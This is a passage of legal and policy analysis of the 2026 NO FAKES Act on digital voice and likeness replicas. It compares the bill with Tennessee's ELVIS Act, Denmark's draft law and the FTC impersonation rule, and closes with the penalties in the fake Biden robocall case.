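Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, lead the bill in the Senate. Their substitute text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or likeness. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real performances whose fundamental character has been changed. The fake Tarn bulletin with Helen Marsh would qualify, as would the video in which a Russian operation put a cloned voice over real footage of Isabelle Bourdon.

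Under the bill, anyone who knowingly shows or distributes a replica to the public without permission would be liable. Marsh would not have to be famous or prove that the video confused viewers or advertised anything. She would have a claim over a free video of her replica announcing a false election result, which she might not have under New York's statute.

A living person could not sell this right, but could license it for up to ten years in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. Union agreements that cover digital replicas could set other terms. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly could renew it until seventy years after death.

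The bill would give Tarn no right of its own. If a scammer put an invented presenter behind the Tarn desk, nobody would have a claim under the bill, because the presenter is not a real person and the bill does not cover logos, studio sets or formats. It does not cover names either. Doppelganger's operators put a real journalist's byline and photograph on their copy of The Washington Post, but neither is a digital replica. The bill would also not cover the false Guardian story that Cohere's model attributed to Luke Harding, or the advice that Grammarly attributed to Julia Angwin.

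A broadcaster could get around part of this problem by contract. The bill lets a company sue if it holds a licence to authorise the use of someone's voice or likeness, so Tarn could ask Marsh for one when it hires her. Record companies would not need such a licence, because they could sue over a replica of any recording artist under an exclusive contract with them. The bill has no equivalent for broadcasters and their presenters.

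### News, satire and the deadpan video

The bill excludes several uses of a replica:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it;
- documentaries and biographical works, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part;
- "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", if the use is consistent with the public interest;
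- fleeting or negligible uses; and
- advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to them.

The exclusions do not apply to sexually explicit replicas. A real news programme could show the fake Tarn bulletin in a report about scams, but the bulletin's maker could not claim the exclusion for news, because the bulletin is not "bona fide" news.

The video of a sleepy Danny Pell telling jokes to sheep is plainly parody. The deadpan video, in which a realistic Pell mocks the president, is harder to classify. Documentaries lose their protection if they look authentic, but the satire exclusion has no such condition. The deadpan video's maker could therefore argue that satire of a president qualifies even if viewers think Pell really said it. Pell would answer that taking a comedian's place to attract his audience is neither bona fide satire nor in the public interest. The bill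 doesn't define "bona fide" satire or "public interest", so judges would have to decide case by case.

The bill expressly rules out disclaimers as a defence, so an "AI-generated" label would not by itself prevent liability. This protects Marsh, since viewers may believe she approved a labelled replica. It disadvantages a satirist whose label makes the joke obvious, though the label might still help show that the satire was genuine.

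Unusually, the bill also excuses a purely coincidental likeness only if the person is not publicly known or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. David Greene, the former radio host who says Google copied his voice, may lose under California common law if Google's paid actor simply sounds like him. Under the bill, Google might be liable even if the resemblance were coincidental, but Greene would have to show that Google knew the voice was an unauthorised replica. The bill would not apply to anything Google did before the bill became law.

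### Notices, copies and counter-notices

Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims, and under its own terms the bill would count as an intellectual property law. Marsh could therefore sue Meta in San Francisco without proving that Meta's own tools helped create the advertisement, which Andrew Forrest must prove. This classification may be the bill's most useful provision for people whose faces appear in scams.

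The platform would first have to receive a notice or a court order, or deliberately avoid receiving one. The notice must identify the person and the material, and state in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. The platform must then remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". That could be faster than the sixty hours that the Delhi High Court allowed Meta and Google in Rajat Sharma's case, but it also lets a slow platform argue that faster removal was not feasible.

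A site that mainly hosts users' uploads would also have to remove later copies of the same work by matching its digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file. The match would have to be precise enough that confusion with a different file is effectively impossible. This requirement would cover the same bulletin uploaded from a new account, but not a newly generated version or copies that were already online when the platform processed the notice.

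The person who posted the video could send a counter-notice. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, presents this procedure as better protection for free speech. It would be burdensome for an amateur comedian, who would have to sign the counter-notice before a notary, supply an address and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform would send a copy to the person who complained. It could still choose not to restore the video, or restore it only after at least fourteen days, when a joke about the week's news would be worth little.

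The bill penalises false notices. Someone who knowingly misrepresents a video as an unlawful replica would owe $25,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees in some cases. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A politician who sent fifty notices about a satirist without considering the exclusions in good faith could therefore owe $1.25 million. The same penalty applies to counter-notices, so an individual who falsely defended a video in one could owe five times the fixed damages for posting it.

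### What a defendant would pay

A successful claimant could choose between a fixed sum and their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater.

| Defendant | Fixed sum for a replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

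The court would also have to make a losing defendant pay the claimant's reasonable legal fees, and could add punitive damages for deliberate violations. Claimants would have three years to sue from the time they discovered the fake, or should have discovered it. That is much better for someone like the voice actor Paul Lehrman, who may have missed New York's one-year limit.

These sums would not deter an anonymous scammer. If the fake bulletin earned $20,000, a court could award Marsh that profit. Under the deterrence model's illustrative figures, the scammer has a 1.2% chance of ever paying, so the expected cost is $240, plus whatever the fees and punitive damages add.

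The bill could improve the chance of identifying the scammer. Marsh could send a court clerk a copy of her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration, and the clerk would have to issue the subpoena if the paperwork was in order. If this raised the chance of identification from 5% to 50%, the scammer's expected cost would rise to $2,400, still far less than the scam brings in. The subpoena also wouldn't reveal the scammer's real name if the platform had only a false one.

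The higher sums for platforms could matter more. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply would reach the maximum of $750,000 per work after displaying one video 150 times. Meta allegedly earns more than that from scam advertisements in an hour. But if a thousand of these advertisements each counted as a separate work, the maximum would be $750 million, or about 39 days of that revenue. Meta could avoid most of this risk by removing what people report, which is presumably what the sponsors want.

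### When a toolmaker is liable

Under the bill, the company behind an AI tool would be liable only if it supplies a product or service that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", that has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that, or that the company or someone working with it markets for that purpose. The company must also know that the product or service meets one of these conditions, or deliberately avoid knowing it. An online service that hosts other people's tools gets the same notice procedure as it does for videos.

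The bill makes any other toolmaker immune from direct and secondary liability for replicas that its users publish. A video generator that ignored fifty notices about one scammer would therefore not be liable to Marsh under the bill. This result is much closer to the Supreme Court's copyright rule in *Cox* than to the knowledge test that still applies to trademarks. The immunity covers only the new right, so it would not affect Tarn's trademark claim against the same generator.

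A downloadable "Helen Marsh voice" would almost certainly meet the first condition. A service advertised as able to "make any newsreader sell your product" might not, because it does not specifically identify anyone. If its advertisements showed Marsh and several other real newsreaders, it would be easier to argue that the service meets the condition. The requirement protects general-purpose software, but sellers of cloning services may also be able to avoid meeting it by not identifying anyone in their advertisements.

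The immunity covers supplying a tool but not publishing its output. When Grok posted altered photographs on X, for example, a company was both supplying software and displaying the photographs to the public. The people pictured could rely on the bill's provision on display if the company had the required notice or knowledge.

### Why the bill has not passed

The 2026 bill is the fourth version since a discussion draft in 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Its sponsors introduced it on 20 May as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by unanimous voice vote on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026), and it reached the Senate calendar six days later. BillTrack50 (2026) lists sixteen Senate sponsors, eight from each party.

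Some disagreement did not show in the vote. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* notes that Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns at the committee meeting, and that Democrat Alex Padilla raised the issue of platforms' obligations.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but lets any senator block the bill. Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might apply to AI-generated videos of the kind President Trump shares, or to satire from The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Coons said Congress had already held hearings and revised the text, and called the bill "the most baked,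 ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected more broadly to the 2025 version. It argued that platforms would remove lawful speech whenever they received a complaint, build filters that cannot recognise parody, and reveal anonymous users on the complainant's word. The 2026 text addresses some of these objections with the counter-notice and the penalty for careless complaints. It does not address the one about anonymity, because a clerk would only check the forms, with no *Dendrite* hearing before a user is identified.

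The objection to filters is weaker than it seems, because the Coons and Blackburn text rejects any general duty to monitor and requires only a search for matching copies. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported instead that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses. Comparing new uploads with a list still burdens a small website somewhat, but it doesn't require software to judge whether a new video is a joke.

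Over-removal is the more serious risk, because a platform loses only one video if it removes a lawful parody but could owe at least $25,000 if it leaves up an unlawful replica. The bill reduces this incentive to over-remove by limiting a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a replica. It gives no similar protection to a platform that recognised a replica but reasonably believed it was satire, and adding one would be a sensible amendment.

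### Tennessee's law and Denmark's proposal

Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act already covers tools made primarily to imitate a particular person without authorisation. The maker of a general-purpose generator is therefore as safe from liability in Tennessee as it would be under NO FAKES. The federal bill would reach slightly further, because a company's marketing could make it liable even if its software had other purposes.

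The ELVIS Act also lets record companies sue on behalf of their artists, and makes a violation a misdemeanour as well as a civil wrong. A newsreader in Nashville can sue under it, but it gives her station no claim over its name or format. No well-known ruling has yet applied the tool clause, so it is hard to say how judges would determine a product's primary purpose. NO FAKES would preserve state laws on replicas in expressive works that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, but would override many later ones. States could still pass laws on sexual and election-related replicas, within the free-speech limits that courts have set.

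In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright law to let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice or other personal characteristics without consent. The protection would last until fifty years after the person's death. The draft set a start date of 31 March 2026, and no well-known judgment yet shows how Danish courts would apply it.

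The Danish draft handles satire more precisely than the American bill. It exempts caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important public interests. A realistic Danny Pell joking about a president would probably be exempt, but one falsely announcing that polling stations had closed would not. Courts would still have to decide what counts as a serious danger.

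The Danish draft targets people who publish imitations and lacks the American clauses on toolmakers. It sets no fixed damages, so a claimant would rely on removal and Denmark's ordinary compensation rules. Like NO FAKES and the ELVIS Act, it protects people rather than organizations, so a Danish broadcaster would need trademark or marketing law to act against an invented presenter shown under its logo.

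### The rule against posing as a business

The FTC's rule on impersonating governments and businesses fills some of this gap. It forbids posing as a business or government body, or misrepresenting an affiliation with one, if the deception is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. The FTC's examples include the deceptive use of a company's logo and web or email addresses that misspell its name.

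The fake bulletin would break the rule in two ways, because it poses as Tarn and falsely suggests that Tarn supports the investment scheme. The rule counts non-profit organisations that provide goods or services as businesses, so a public broadcaster would qualify. It also covers posing as a company's employee, which includes the imitation of Marsh. The FTC would not have to prove that Tarn owned goodwill or a registered trademark, and it would not matter whether the presenter was real.

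Impersonating a business was illegal before the rule, but the FTC had difficulty recovering money from those responsible. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use one of its main powers to sue to recover money for consumers. When someone breaks a specific rule, the FTC can seek compensation for victims. It can also seek civil penalties, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful.

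If a court treated each of 300 defrauded viewers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for the Tarn bulletin would be about $15.9 million. Courts rarely impose penalties close to such totals. Reader's Digest, for example, sent nearly 18 million misleading mailings in breach of an FTC order. An appeals court accepted in 1981 that each mailing was a violation, but the penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing.

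Tarn cannot sue under the rule or make the FTC bring a case, and it would receive none of the money. The rule also applies only to conduct in or affecting commerce. It probably doesn't cover a false election result under Tarn's logo, or propaganda given away in a copied newspaper, unless the deception influences a consumer decision.

| Fake | Claim under NO FAKES | Case under the FTC rule |
|---|---|---|
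| Marsh recommends an investment at the Tarn desk | Marsh | Yes |
| Invented presenter recommends it under Tarn's logo | Nobody | Yes |
| Marsh announces a false election result in a free video | Marsh | Probably not |
| Copied newspaper website publishes free propaganda | Nobody | Probably not |

### How the FTC has used the rule

In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases and shut down 13 websites impersonating the agency. By June 2026, it reported a dozen enforcement actions and more than $70 million recovered for consumers. People reported losing $2.95 billion to business and government impersonators in 2024, so the FTC's recoveries over about two years equal roughly 2.4% of that year's reported losses.

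The cases the FTC has named concern tax help, health insurance, debt relief and money-making schemes, and none involves a fake broadcaster or newspaper. One defendant, MediaAlpha, which finds customers for insurance companies, agreed to pay $45 million to settle allegations that it had misled people looking for health insurance. If the FTC's total includes this settlement, one established company supplied most of the money. That is an encouraging result against a business with an address and assets, but it is little guide to what would happen with an anonymous deepfake maker.

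The FTC proposed going further in February 2024, when it asked for comments on a ban on impersonating individuals and warned that AI deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge" this kind of fraud. It also proposed to make suppliers, which could have included AI companies, liable if they provided goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that impersonators would use them to break the rule.

That wording resembles the trademark test in *Inwood*, and would have put a video-generator company that ignored fifty notices at serious risk of liability. In a later notice, however, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". It kept the proposal on impersonating individuals and scheduled a hearing for January 2025. Without the supplier provision, the rule reaches an AI company only if the company itself poses as someone else or misrepresents an affiliation.

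### The fake Biden call

An AI-generated call from January 2024 shows how large fixed penalties work when the maker is known. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters heard a copy of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party leader, who was not involved.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call. He had paid a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter said it took less than twenty minutes and cost him a dollar. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI, and boasted he had spent $500 and received millions of dollars' worth of attention.

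The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID with harmful intent, not for cloning Biden's voice. The case was simpler than a trademark or publicity claim because the FCC did not have to decide whether the call was commercial or whether Biden's voice had market value. Under NO FAKES, the recording would probably count as one work, with fixed damages of $5,000, and the right to sue would belong to Biden, not to the voters who received the call.

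New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because he had not put his name on the ballot. The case shows that a person can admit responsibility for a fake without admitting a crime, and that a statute written for a particular kind of deception may not cover unusual facts.

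Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also brought a civil suit against Kramer. He did not defend it, and a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters a total of $22,500. He publicly refused, as he had with the FCC fine, and there is no sign that he has paid either. The FCC cannot collect an unpaid fine by itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue him for it.

In the deterrence model, the chance of identifying Kramer was 100%, and the FCC's $6 million fine was 12,000 times what he said he had spent. The weak point was collecting the fine, and raising it to $60 million would not have helped because a person who does not pay the smaller fine will not pay the larger one.

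Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, down from the $2 million fine the FCC had proposed, and to check its customers and their caller ID information more carefully. Lingo had not made the recording, but unlike Kramer, it needed to stay on good terms with the agency that regulates its business.
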